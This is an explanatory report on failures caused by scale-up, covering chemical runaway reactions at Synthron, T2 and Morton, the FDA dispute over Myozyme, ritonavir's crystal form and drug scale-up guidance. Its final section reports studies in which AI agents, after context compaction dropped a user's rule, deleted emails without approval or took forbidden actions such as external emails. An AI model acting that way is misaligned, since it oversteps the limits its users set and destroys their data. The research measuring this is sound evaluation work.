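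The factory was also short of one of its two solvents. The superintendent and the manager made up half the shortfall with the other solvent, which boils at a higher temperature, and used slightly less solvent in total. The monomer was therefore 27% more concentrated, and the mixture boiled almost 5 degrees hotter. The plant chemist had estimated that the change of solvents would raise the boiling point by about one degree, but nobody considered the effect of the extra monomer. Laboratory tests for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the changes together raised the maximum heat output to at least 2.3 times that of the standard recipe.

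How the superintendent added the extra monomer mattered more than the 12% increase itself. Enlarging both stages in proportion would have increased the first load by only 12%, and putting all the extra monomer into the slow feed would not have increased it at all. Either choice would have produced the same amount of additive. The investigators published heat curves for the standard and modified recipes but not for these alternatives, so it isn't certain that a proportional batch would have been safe.

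The condenser may have had little capacity to spare even before the change. Rust, scale and sediment had collected on its water side over 30 years, probably cutting its capacity by at least a quarter. Synthron had no record of its capacity. A previous plant manager had usually sized new batches by increasing them until the condenser was close to flooding or some other limit was near. In a simulation by Copelli and colleagues, the condenser caught only about 40% of the vapour even with the standard recipe. However, their recipe for the accident has 45% more monomer in the whole batch, while the investigators found 12% more, so the simulation is weaker evidence than the laboratory tests.

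Several other failures turned the loss of control into an explosion. Workers had long secured the reactor's hatch with four clamps instead of the specified 18, so flammable vapour leaked out at less than a third of the pressure the vessel could withstand. The reactor had no high-pressure alarm and no automatic emergency cooling. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a clean condenser and automatic emergency cooling together would probably have prevented the accident.

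### T2 Laboratories' 175 batches

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made the petrol additive MCMT. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), one of the company's two owners, a chemist, worked out the process from old patents and ran about 110 test batches in a 1-litre glass reactor in 2000 and 2001. The reactor sometimes needed heating but never cooling. The chemist reported no extreme release of heat and said the temperature never went above 193 °C.

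The first step of the process mixed molten sodium with another ingredient in a solvent called diglyme. The intended reaction gave off heat, but above about 199 °C the sodium also began to react with the solvent, much more violently. This second reaction was the main hazard, and the laboratory work had stopped about six degrees below the temperature at which it began. Neither owner had worked with reactive chemical processes before, and they probably did not know about the second reaction.

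T2 bought a used 2,450-gallon reactor and made its first full-scale batch in January 2004. The first step produced unexpected heat, so T2 added cooling there. In Batch 5 the reaction ran out of control, and Batch 10 also got hotter than planned. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches, which made it hard to tell what was causing the trouble. After Batch 11, the other owner, a chemical engineer, told investors that the plant had started up successfully. In July 2005, at Batch 42, T2 made the batches a third larger. The investigators found no record that T2 had analysed the process further, although the larger batches could release more energy and probably needed different cooling and pressure relief.

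On 19 December 2007, an operator started Batch 175. At about 182 °C he probably turned on the cooling, as the procedure required, but the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 p.m. he had a colleague call the owners to report a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including the engineer who co-owned the company, and injured 32.

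The U.S. Chemical Safety Board then recreated the reaction in a 116-millilitre cell, about a ninth of the volume of the chemist's glass reactor. Like a large vessel, the cell lost little heat through its walls, and it had baffles and strong stirring to break the molten sodium into small droplets. In the first two tests the cell was open, and evaporation cooled the mixture. When the investigators sealed the cell and used T2's normal recipe, the second reaction raised the temperature at up to 1,300 degrees a minute and burst the cell. Two further tests with only sodium and solvent in the sealed cell indicated that these two were responsible for the second reaction.

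A small vessel could therefore reveal the hazard if it kept its heat in as a large one does. The 110 laboratory batches used the same recipe but did not reproduce the large vessel's heat loss. The cell was a scale-down model in the sense used for the *E. coli* tank, though the investigators built it after the accident.

The larger reactor was only part of the cause. With cooling, T2 had completed well over a hundred batches in it, so the enlargement did not make an explosion inevitable. It made the process depend on cooling that the laboratory version had not needed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board named T2's failure to recognise the runaway hazard as the root cause, and added two contributing causes:

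- *Cooling without a backup.* A single stuck valve or blocked pipe could stop the cooling water. T2 ran the parts until they failed, and at least one drain valve had already done so during production. The investigators considered insufficient cooling the only credible trigger, but could not identify which part had failed.
- *Inadequate pressure relief.* The reactor had a disk designed to burst and release gas at 400 pounds per square inch. Once the second reaction had begun, a disk of any size set at that pressure would probably not have saved the vessel. If the existing disk had been set to burst at 75 pounds, the liquid would probably have boiled off during the first reaction, taking heat and ingredients with it, before the second could start.

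One of T2's design consultants had recommended a formal study of what could go wrong as the company scaled up. The investigators found no evidence that T2 did the study, and concluded that a thorough one would probably have led the company to run the heat tests it had not done.

### Morton International's larger kettles

Morton International made a yellow fuel dye at its plant in Paterson, New Jersey. In 1996 it moved production from 1,000-gallon to 2,000-gallon vessels to reduce contamination between dyes of different colours. It also increased the batch size by about 9%. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident* calculates that the two changes together left about 10% less cooling surface for each gallon of ingredients. Morton did not put either change through its own safety review.

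Before the change, 5 of 25 batches overheated. Afterwards, 3 of 6 did. The increase fits the theory, but the sample is small. Even if the change had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. On 8 April 1998, the next batch had a runaway reaction and exploded, injuring nine workers. The investigators thought the most likely triggers were a high starting temperature, too much steam heating and late cooling. The reduced cooling surface made such errors harder for the operators to correct.

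Morton had made a more important change before it sold any of the dye. Its researchers in England had controlled the heat by adding one ingredient in four portions and letting the reaction subside after each. The Paterson plant added everything at the start and then heated the mixture. This reduced workers' exposure to a toxic ingredient, but it meant that all the material that could feed a runaway reaction was in the kettle at once. Synthron later did the same in part when it enlarged its first load.

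Unlike T2, Morton had already found its second reaction. Tests in 1987 showed that the finished dye broke down violently at high temperatures, and the researchers sent safety recommendations to Paterson in 1989. But the information package that the plant used to design the process left out the breakdown reaction. In 1995, a review team at the plant marked the possibility of a runaway "Not Applicable".

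### Three patterns in the accidents

*A small increase can cross a threshold.* Whether 12% more heat is dangerous depends on how much cooling capacity is left. A condenser running at half its capacity can absorb the increase, but one running at 95% cannot. Synthron habitually enlarged new batches until they approached a limit, which used up the spare capacity and made later increases more dangerous. The compaction in Yue's inbox was also a threshold, though not a physical one. Accident investigators see only the increases that end badly, so their reports cannot show how often a company makes a batch 12% larger without trouble. A change of scale is also only one of many causes of runaways. The Joint Research Centre studied 90 accidents and found at least seven in which the company had no procedure for reviewing changes of any kind.

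*A hazard can go unnoticed at small scale.* At MFG Chemical in Georgia, staff made three test batches in a 30-gallon reactor before the first production batch in a 4,000-gallon one. If the two reactors had the same shape, the larger had about a fifth as much cooling surface per gallon. According to a U.S. Chemical Safety Board appendix on similar accidents, the company had designed its laboratory tests to increase yield and reduce cost, and they did not reveal a second heat-producing reaction. The production batch, which also used a different recipe, ran away in April 2004 and released a toxic cloud that sent 154 people to hospital.

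Even a laboratory test for the hazard can overstate the safe temperature. Etchells describes a material that broke down at 270 to 299 °C in published laboratory tests. After an explosion, investigators found that it would break down at 153 °C in the plant. A large vessel retains heat from a slow reaction that a small sample would lose, and a long production run gives that heat more time to build up. Semenov had pointed out decades earlier that the temperature at which a substance ignites depends on how the heat escapes, so it is not a fixed property of the substance.

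*Past successes are weak evidence of a safety margin that nobody has measured.* T2 made 133 batches at the larger size before the one that exploded. If each batch had carried the same independent 2.2% risk of an explosion, T2 would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 133 in a row. At its final pace of three batches a week, that risk would mean an explosion every 15 weeks on average. The record of success ruled out a very high risk, but it could not rule out a risk that no chemical company would accept.

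The risk may also have grown over time. Synthron's condenser had become dirtier, and mineral scale may have built up in T2's cooling jacket. Earlier batches would then have had more spare cooling than later ones, so a count of successes would make the process look safer than it had become.

The temperatures of the earlier batches provided useful evidence that a count of finished batches would not have shown. Morton's operators wrote "cooling water of no use" on the sheet for one batch in 1997 but still finished it. Some supervisors knew about the high temperatures but treated them as a quality problem because the dye came out worse. Operators recalled a temperature of 180 to 200 °C in the last batch before the explosion, and the dye began to break down at about 195 °C.

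## How do drug makers and their regulators treat a change of scale?

Synthron's superintendent could enlarge a batch without asking anyone outside the factory, but a drug maker usually has to persuade a regulator that the larger batches contain the same medicine. Repeating the clinical trials would take years, so the maker relies mainly on laboratory tests. The maker and the regulator often argue about whether those tests cover every difference that could matter to a patient. Regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan and Canada all faced this question over the enzyme drug Myozyme, and the Americans answered it differently from the rest.

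### How a larger tank can change a protein's sugars

Myozyme treats Pompe disease, an inherited lack of an enzyme that breaks down glycogen, a stored form of sugar. Glycogen builds up in the heart and other muscles, and babies with the severe form usually die within a year. The American company Genzyme made the missing enzyme, alglucosidase alfa, in hamster cells that carried the human gene. Patients receive it by infusion every other week.

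The gene fixes the order of the enzyme's 896 amino acids, so the cells build the same chain in any tank, but it does not fix the attached sugars in the same way. Other enzymes in the cell attach branched sugars at seven points, then trim and extend them. How far they get depends on the cell's supply of sugar building blocks, the temperature, the acidity of the liquid and the ammonia built up in it. Enzymes from dead cells can also strip sugars off the finished protein while it is still in the tank. A larger tank can alter several of these conditions because feed, oxygen and waste take longer to spread, which is also what harmed the *E. coli*.

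Two of the sugars matter most. Mannose-6-phosphate binds to a receptor on the surface of muscle and other cells, and the cells then carry the enzyme to the lysosome, the compartment where the glycogen collects. According to the review *Mannose-6-phosphate glycan for lysosomal targeting*, the amount of this sugar has often determined how well such drugs work. Sialic acid caps the ends of some branches, and enzyme with less of it may enter the liver more easily, leaving less for the muscles.

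*Nonclinical comparability studies of recombinant human arylsulfatase A addressing manufacturing process changes* (Wright, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that changes meant to make production of another enzyme drug more robust and efficient raised its content of both sugars. But a difference in sugars does not always lead to a detectable difference in patients. Of two drugs for Fabry disease, a related disorder, one worked better in mice, possibly because it carried more mannose-6-phosphate. A clinical study of 34 patients found no significant difference between them, though a study that small could easily have missed one.

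### Myozyme at 160, 2,000 and 4,000 litres

Genzyme grew the cells in tanks of 30 and 60 litres, then 160 litres, then 2,000. PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2007), the Japanese regulator's review of the drug, shows that Genzyme also changed the process at the last step. It added an ingredient to the seed culture, the smaller culture that supplies cells for the main tank, and PMDA considered this the most important change. Genzyme also moved a filtration step later in the purification. Any difference in the product could therefore have come from these changes as well as from the larger tank.

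Laboratory tests of the enzyme's structure, its breakdown products, its binding to the receptor and its uptake by patients' cells showed no significant differences between scales. In a nonclinical study, however, the 2,000-litre and 160-litre products behaved somewhat differently in the body. Further analysis linked the drug's level in the blood to its sialic acid content. Batches from the 2,000-litre tank tended to have slightly less sialic acid but stayed within the range of the 160-litre batches. PMDA judged that this had no major effect on efficacy. All the batches cleared glycogen similarly, and the batches in earlier clinical studies had varied even more with no reported difference in results. Health Canada's *Summary Basis of Decision for Myozyme* (2007) also found the scales comparable.

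In spring 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the enzyme from the 160-litre bioreactor, while the European regulator approved it only from the 2,000-litre one (BioCentury, *A liter dissimilar*, 2008). The smaller tank could not supply every US patient, so Genzyme reserved its output for children. From May 2007, with the FDA's cooperation, Genzyme gave the 2,000-litre product free to severely affected adults while seeking approval to sell it.

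In April 2008 the FDA told Genzyme that its 2,000-litre product was different from the smaller-scale one because their carbohydrate structures differed, and that it needed its own licence application. Chemistry World's *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up* notes that these carbohydrates help the enzyme get into muscle. By then about 900 patients worldwide were taking the 2,000-litre product, according to Genzyme's *US Myozyme Manufacturing Update* (2008). The company closed the free programme, which had 138 American adults in it, to new patients. It also cut its sales forecast for the year by $45 million in the announcement carried by BioSpace's *Genzyme Corporation Falls on Myozyme Approval Delay*.

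Genzyme's new application rested on a trial in 90 older children and adults. Sixty received the 2,000-litre product and 30 a placebo. Kammerman (2008) reviewed the trial for the FDA in *Statistical Comments BLA 125291*. Treated patients could walk about 25 metres further in six minutes than at the start, and the placebo group about 3 metres less. In the analysis Kammerman thought most suitable, a gap that large would arise by chance 3.5% of the time if the drug did nothing. But an algorithm had assigned the patients to keep the groups balanced, and a test that reran the algorithm 10,000 times raised the figure to 6%, just above the usual limit of 5%. The benefit to breathing was clear by every test. The FDA's advisers voted 16 to 1 that the trial had established the drug's effectiveness. Nobody in the trial received the 160-litre product, so the result could not show whether the two products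 were equivalent.

The FDA still withheld approval in early 2009, for reasons largely unrelated to sugars. Pharmaceutical Online's *Genzyme Receives Complete Response Letter From FDA On Lumizyme Application* (2009) lists unfinished plans for a follow-up trial and for managing risks, as well as faults in the factory's microbiological monitoring, equipment maintenance and process controls. Meanwhile, Genzyme had moved to 4,000-litre tanks in Belgium. Bionity's *Genzyme Receives FDA Approval for Lumizyme for Pompe Disease* (2010) reports that the FDA approved the drug made in those tanks in May 2010, under the name Lumizyme. The approval covered only patients aged eight and over who had the slower, late-onset form of the disease and no enlargement of the heart.

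| Tank | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 160 litres | Approved for all patients, April 2006 | Not the approved scale |
| 2,000 litres | Separate application required, April 2008 | Approved for all patients, spring 2006 |
| 4,000 litres | Approved for late-onset patients aged eight and over, May 2010; for all patients, August 2014 | Approved, February 2009 |

On 1 August 2014 the FDA extended its approval of Lumizyme to all patients with Pompe disease. BioCentury's *FDA approves Lumizyme for infantile Pompe's, says comparable to Myozyme* (2014) quotes the FDA's finding that the 160-litre and 4,000-litre products were "chemically and biochemically comparable". United Pompe's *United States Pompe Community Update August 1 2014* (2014) lists the evidence as biochemical analysis, a trial in infants in Taiwan, and supporting data from American patients who had switched from the 160-litre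 to the 4,000-litre product.

### Caution or needless delay?

The FDA was worried because the larger-scale product differed in the part of the molecule that takes the drug into muscle, and babies who depended on the drug could decline quickly. When it restricted Lumizyme in 2010, it cited the risk of rapid progression in infants and in children under eight. The experience of 900 patients was also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Pompe disease progresses at very different speeds and doctors who watched their own patients had no comparison group. They would have noticed if the larger-scale product had not worked at all, but probably not if it had worked a tenth less well. Kammerman's figures suggest that the measured benefit to walking was too uncertain to rule out such a loss.

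The FDA applied similar reasoning to BioMarin, another maker of enzyme drugs. BioMarin lacked the data to show a difference between its clinical and commercial manufacturing sites, and the FDA replied that this did not show that no difference existed. The Pink Sheet's *FDA To Genzyme* links to its report of the case.

Regulators in Europe, Japan and Canada, however, had accepted the larger scale, and the Japanese regulators had examined a difference in sugars and explained why they thought it harmless. The delay meant that most adults who were not already in the free programme had to wait, though the FDA let those in it keep taking the product it would not license. Genzyme's chief executive, Henri Termeer, told Chemistry World that the FDA was "clearly more conservative" than its counterparts.

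The 2014 finding supports the view that the difference was harmless but does not settle the question, because it concerned the 4,000-litre product and the 2008 dispute was about the 2,000-litre one. Genzyme started a trial that directly compared the 160-litre and 4,000-litre products in infants, and planned to enrol 24. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2015) records that the trial had enrolled four infants, only one of them on the 4,000-litre product, when the FDA's decision removed the reason for it. The agency could not draw any conclusion from the trial.

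The study of patients who switched was larger. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2016), 83.7% of patients were stable or better after a year on the 4,000-litre product. But the study had no comparison group of similar patients who stayed on the 160-litre product, so nobody can say whether the rest declined because of the change or because of the disease.

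Lincoln Tsang, an adviser to the British biotechnology industry, told Chemistry World that the American, European and Japanese regulators already shared guidelines on such changes. The relevant guideline, ICH Q5E, requires the old and new products to be highly similar, though not identical. Existing knowledge must also be good enough to predict that any remaining difference will not harm safety or efficacy. Regulators can agree on that standard and still disagree about how much they know. In 2008 nobody had compared the two products directly in patients, so the FDA's doubt was reasonable, but the burden of resolving it fell mostly on people waiting for treatment.

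### Ritonavir's second crystal form

A process can also go wrong after a long run of good batches of the usual size. Abbott Laboratories began selling the HIV drug ritonavir in 1996, partly as capsules that held the drug dissolved in a semi-solid filling. In 1998 batches of capsules started to fail a routine test of how well the drug dissolves, because the ritonavir inside them was crystallizing in a form nobody had seen before.

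The new crystals, called form II, contained the same molecules as the old ones, but the molecules had a different shape and packed together differently. Form II was more stable and much less soluble. According to a passage quoted on a chemist's blog at Imperial College London, it appeared within weeks throughout the areas where the company made the bulk drug and the capsules. The capsules were off the market for almost a year.

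Bauer, Spanton and colleagues (2001), in *Ritonavir*, explain why form II had not been found earlier. Although it is more stable, its first crystals hardly ever form, even with a seed crystal, unless the solution holds far more of the drug than it normally could. They concluded that form II probably appeared because a solution in that state also contained a breakdown product of the drug on which the first crystals could grow.

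The relevant size here was the total amount produced. Suppose such a coincidence has a one in 500 chance of occurring in each batch. A company that makes 20 batches during development then has about a 4% chance of seeing it. Over 1,000 commercial batches the chance is 86%, even if every batch is the same size as those in development. Bauer and colleagues' account is also consistent with a change in conditions. If the breakdown product had become more common by 1998, the risk per batch would have risen, and the early batches would have understated it.

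Once form II existed, the batches were no longer independent. If the solution was concentrated enough, a speck of form II could seed the next batch, so a single rare event became a lasting fault in the factory. An estimate that treated the batches as independent would not account for this, however many batches the company had counted.

### The written rules

The FDA's 1995 guidance on scale-up and post-approval changes (SUPAC) for ordinary tablets and capsules sets a threshold at ten times the size of the pilot batch, or "biobatch", which the company used to study how the body absorbs the drug. Up to that size, the company can report the change in its next annual report if it uses equipment of the same design and operating principle and keeps the same recipe, procedures and controls. Above it, the company must file a supplement to its licence with more evidence, including how much of the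 drug dissolves at several points in time and how the product holds up during three months of accelerated ageing.

Similarity theory does not show that a tenfold change of scale is safe. Synthron lost control of a reaction after enlarging a batch by 12%, while many mixing operations work well at a hundred times their original size. SUPAC's tenfold boundary determines how much evidence a company must send to the regulator for a fairly well-understood kind of product. SUPAC does not cover proteins like Myozyme.

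The company always measures the tenfold boundary from the tested batch, so it cannot take one tenfold step and then another from the new size without the extra evidence. Genzyme, by contrast, compared the 160-litre product with that of the 30-litre and 60-litre tanks, and the 2,000-litre product with the 160-litre one. European regulators then accepted the 4,000-litre product because it matched the product from the previous, intermediate scale. Small differences can add up along such a chain. If each of three steps lowers some property by 4%, and the company tolerates a 5% drop per step, every comparison succeeds while the property falls by almost 12%.

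Other rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines. The second revision of ICH Q8 (2009) covers the "design space", the combinations of materials and settings within which a company has demonstrated good quality. The company may establish its design space at any scale, but it has to justify applying small-scale results to production and discuss what could go wrong when scaling up.

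Under ICH Q8, a company that wants its design space to cover several sizes of equipment should describe it with parameters that do not depend on scale. For a product that is sensitive to shear, the tearing action of a moving liquid, the company could specify the shear rate instead of the stirring speed. A fixed stirring speed would not protect the product, because the blade tips move faster in a larger tank. Companies can also include dimensionless numbers in the description.

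ICH Q11, a 2012 guideline on active ingredients, requires a small-scale model to account for the effects of scale and represent the intended commercial process. For biological products, a company that demonstrates this can propose fewer validation tests on full-size batches, but data from those batches must still confirm the small-scale results.

The FDA's guidance on process validation, from 2011, divides the work into three stages:

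- *Process design.* The company works out how the process behaves, often in laboratory or pilot equipment, and decides what to control. It needs to know how far that equipment differs from the factory's.
- *Process qualification.* It checks the building and equipment, then makes commercial batches under normal conditions with more sampling than usual. The guidance sets no fixed number of batches, so the company has to justify its choice.
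- *Continued process verification.* It goes on collecting and analysing data for as long as it makes the product, to catch drift and unexpected variation.

The third stage allows for hazards that a few qualifying batches would not show. A routine test on the finished capsules caught ritonavir's second crystal form, which development work had failed to predict.

A newer guideline, ICH Q13 (2022), covers continuous manufacturing, in which material flows through the equipment without a break. A company can then make a larger batch by running the same equipment for longer at the same rate. This avoids the problem of moving to a bigger tank but creates others. ICH Q13 tells companies to consider overheating, material build-up and gradual drift in performance, which may not appear in a shorter run.

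### Qualifying a scale-down model

Before a company can rely on a scale-down model, it has to qualify the model by showing that it reproduces the full process closely enough for a stated purpose. The company first chooses what to keep the same at both scales, since it usually can't match everything. Then it runs the model alongside the full process, preferably with the same raw materials and cells from the same seed culture, so that any difference in the results is likely to come from the equipment.

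Columns for purifying proteins are comparatively easy to model at a small scale. Liquid flows down through a bed of beads that hold back some molecules and let others pass. A column 100 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres deep can be modelled with a column of the same depth that is only 1 centimetre wide. If the liquid moves down both at the same speed, it spends the same time among the beads, but the model uses a ten-thousandth of the material. The main mismatch is that a larger share of the liquid in the model runs close to the wall.

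Companies need such models to test whether a process removes viruses, because no company would deliberately put viruses into its factory. For Myozyme, PMDA reviewed tests in which Genzyme had added four kinds of virus to material at several purification steps. Together, the steps reduced each kind by a factor of at least a trillion. Genzyme tested some of the columns with reused beads as well as new ones, since a column may work less well as it ages.

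The company then compares the outputs of the model and the plant, which for a bioreactor include cell growth, the amount of product, and the product's impurities and sugars. It has to decide beforehand how large a difference it will accept, because a poor experiment can find "no significant difference" even when the true gap is large. Suppose the limit for one sugar is 5% in either direction. After three runs, the model averages 4% below the plant, with an uncertainty range from 11% below to 3% above. The difference is not significant, but the model does not qualify because the true gap could be as large as 11%. After a dozen runs, the estimate is 2% below, with a range from 3.5% to 0.5% below. The difference is now statistically significant, but the model qualifies because the whole range is within the limit, provided that the company allows for the gap when it uses the results.

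A match on one output is weak evidence of a match on another. A bench vessel could have qualified as a model of the large *E. coli* tank's production rate but not of its cell yield. The vessel would have needed glucose-rich and glucose-poor zones to reproduce the lost yield. Similarly, a short test that models an agent's long task would have to force the compactions that the long task causes.

The hardest limit to deal with is that the company can usually compare the model with the factory only at the target settings, because that is where the factory aims to run. The company then uses the model to explore temperatures or feed rates that it would not risk in a full-size batch. Agreement at the target makes agreement at those settings more plausible, but a second mechanism may take over there, as the reaction between sodium and solvent did at T2. Accidental departures from the target in the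 factory can help, because the company can repeat them in the model and compare the results.

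## What changes when an agent's input grows?

A longer input can weaken the effect of a user's rule in two ways. The scaffold may compact the history and leave the rule out of the summary, or the rule may stay in the history but have less influence as more text follows it. Researchers measured both effects in 2025 and 2026, and their results conflict on whether an agent reliably obeys a rule it can still read.

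### How compaction works

Wang and colleagues write the usual trigger for compaction as ℓ ≥ αL, where ℓ is the length of the history, L is the longest context the model accepts, and α is a fraction the developer chooses. If L is 128,000 tokens and α is 0.8, the scaffold compacts at about 102,000 tokens. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) calls this reactive compaction and contrasts it with periodic compaction, which happens after a fixed number of turns or tokens.

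Developers disagree about when it is best to compact an agent's context. Some scaffolds wait until the window is almost full, but *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agent systems often compact well before then, because models become less accurate as the context grows. Evaluators therefore have to look up the setting in the scaffold they are testing.

The agent pauses while a model writes the summary, then resumes with a new context. In the scaffold that Salle and colleagues used, the new context held the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), the summary and an instruction to continue, but not the user's original message.

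The summary stays short however long the history is. When the history was 100,000 tokens long, Wang and colleagues' summaries averaged 1/182 of its length. This ratio has no units and might serve as a similarity criterion. One model wrote about 530 tokens to summarise 10,000 tokens of an agent's work and about 630 to summarise 100,000, so the longer history got about an eighth as much summary per thousand tokens.

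Compaction repeats during a long job. *RECAP* (2026) explains that each later compaction summarises the previous summary and whatever has happened since. A rule omitted from one summary can appear in the next only if it has come up again in the meantime.

### Why summaries keep goals and lose rules

Summaries omit rules partly because of how the summarisation prompt is worded. Anthropic's default prompt, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, instructs the model to write a summary that lets the work continue and mentions "the state, next steps, learnings etc." A rule such as "ask before deleting" is none of these. But OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, and the prompt in Salle and colleagues' experiments included an instruction to list constraints that should persist, and both still produced summaries without the rules.

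Salle and colleagues suggest that a model's summary may omit rules because the model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and it needs the rules only to continue correctly. Training may reinforce this. *RECAP* notes that when developers train an agent to write its own summaries, the reward usually depends on the outcome of the whole task, so the summaries receive only indirect feedback. If breaking a rule does not lower the reward, a summary that omits the rule can get the same reward as one that includes it.

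Rules are also more likely to be lost when more text separates them from the request for a summary. People often state a rule at the start of a job, while the request comes at the end, so a larger input increases the distance between them. Wang and colleagues placed the same rules at different points in 100,000-token histories of tool-using agents. With OpenClaw's prompt, the open model gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the rules placed in the first user message, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last message. When the researchers halved the history, retention rose to 59% for rules at the start but hardly changed for rules at the end.

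### The inbox test

Wang and colleagues built a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked a gpt-oss-120b agent to suggest deletions but not delete anything until told to. The scaffold compacted the agent's context at 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's prompt. A script then sent messages such as "Keep going", none of which authorised a deletion. The delete tool took effect immediately, so only the instruction protected the emails.

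The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept it (8%). In one case the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten emails.

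The researchers made 20 runs up to the point of compaction and continued each one five times with different wording. Sessions from the same run shared a summary, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of sessions. The test also had no control group that read the same amount of mail without compaction. The agent's behaviour changed after compaction, but this test alone cannot rule out that the longer session contributed.

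Wang and colleagues then tested 15 rules of various kinds, inserting each one at the start of 50 long histories from each of three sources: ordinary chats, tool-using agents and research agents. On average, the shortened histories kept about 17% of the rules, or about 6% when GPT-5.4-mini was excluded. Two methods that shorten the text without summarizing it kept almost none. GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's prompt kept 98% in the research histories but under 7% in the chats.

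When the histories of tool-using agents were compacted, rule retention reached about 90% for histories of only 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew. A rule that survives compaction in a short trial may therefore be lost in a longer job. To test for this, the trial would need to compact a history about as long as the one compacted in the real job.

Compaction methods did not do much better at keeping rules that people had written for real work. Wang and colleagues took 126 such rules from software projects' issue pages, along with the records of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 29% of the rules. Even so, when a model had to choose after compaction between a response that followed the rule and one that broke it, it chose the one that followed the rule at least 80% of the time. Many of these rules asked for something the model would probably have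 done anyway. Losing a rule does the most damage when the rule forbids something the agent would otherwise do.

### Does losing a rule make an agent break it?

Chen (2026) tested this in *Governance Decay* with scenarios that each stated a rule, added a stretch of harmless work, and then made a request that the rule forbade. For example, a company might ban emails to outside addresses, and the user would later ask the agent to email a contract to an external lawyer. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action, so the result did not depend on another model's judgement.

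None of the seven models broke the rule when the context contained both the rule and the full history. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1. When Chen never stated the rule, the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so compaction removed much of the benefit of stating it.

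Chen then found a violation rate of 0% when the summary had kept the rule and 38% when it had lost it. Those figures include some compactions that Chen had deliberately disturbed, but the rates were almost the same, at 0% and 40%, when three other models rescored 81 cases by majority vote.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for local rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emails in other languages, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models learn in training to refuse many dangerous requests, so they can do so without a reminder. They don't learn in training that a particular company keeps its purchases under $100, or that a particular user wants to approve deletions.

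The best evidence that the missing rule causes the violations is a test in which Chen removed the rule from a summary given to GLM-5.1, then restored it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of cases when it was missing, and violations returned to zero when it was restored. GLM-5.1 had done well in the main test only because its own summaries usually kept the rule. Given summaries written by DeepSeek's model, it broke the rule 53% of the time. An evaluation therefore has to cover both the model that writes the summaries and the model that acts on them.

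Chen's method is also close to a scale-down model, because Chen forced compaction after a few thousand tokens instead of waiting for a long task to trigger it. Forced compaction may be harsher than the real kind, because Chen set a tight limit on the length of the summaries. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

Salle and colleagues found a much weaker link in longer and more realistic work. In their program-building task, agents broke a rule 0.6% of the time after a summary had dropped it and 0.3% of the time after a summary had kept it. In real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again, and 26 of 137 that the summary had kept. Both differences are in the direction Chen would predict, but either could easily be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 broke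 the rules, it did so before its first compaction, so compaction cannot explain those early violations.

Most of the gap between the two studies' results probably comes from how often the agent has a reason to break the rule. Chen asked for the forbidden action straight after the compaction, whereas half of the instructions dropped in the coding sessions never became relevant again. Suppose an occasion to break a rule arises after 2% of compactions, and an agent without the rule breaks it on 38% of those occasions. The agent would then break the rule after about 0.8% of compactions, close to Salle and colleagues' figure. Chen's result is therefore more useful for predicting what an agent does when the occasion arises, while Salle and colleagues' result better indicates how often agents break rules in that kind of work.

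### Why benchmark scores miss the loss

Task scores are a poor indicator of whether an agent is losing rules. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether it compacted about 15 times per run or about twice. Yet in the program-building task, the first summary had already lost about one of the three rules on average.

Over all the compactions in a run, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out an average of 0.5 of the three rules, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries never left out all three.

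Salle and colleagues call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because they let the agent keep its progress in files and usually state one fixed goal at the start, with no user adding instructions later. In real sessions, users add instructions as they go. Across 269 such instructions from 44 coding sessions, compaction summaries dropped 6% of those that described a feature to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

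Overall, those summaries kept 81% of the instructions, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' tests. The sessions used a different scaffold and different models, and real users may repeat what matters to them, so neither percentage should be treated as a general retention rate.

Salle and colleagues rescored their runs on two benchmarks, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The original scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, however many compactions a run contained. The new scores fell from 0.03 below that average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more. Longer runs also give an agent more time to break a rule, so the decline does not show that compaction was the cause.

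### Long inputs without compaction

A larger context window postpones compaction, but a long input can impair performance even if the scaffold deletes nothing. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 14 to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the input was well within their stated limits. It fell by a similar amount when the relevant information came immediately before the question. A model given a long input may therefore fail to apply a rule that it can repeat on request.

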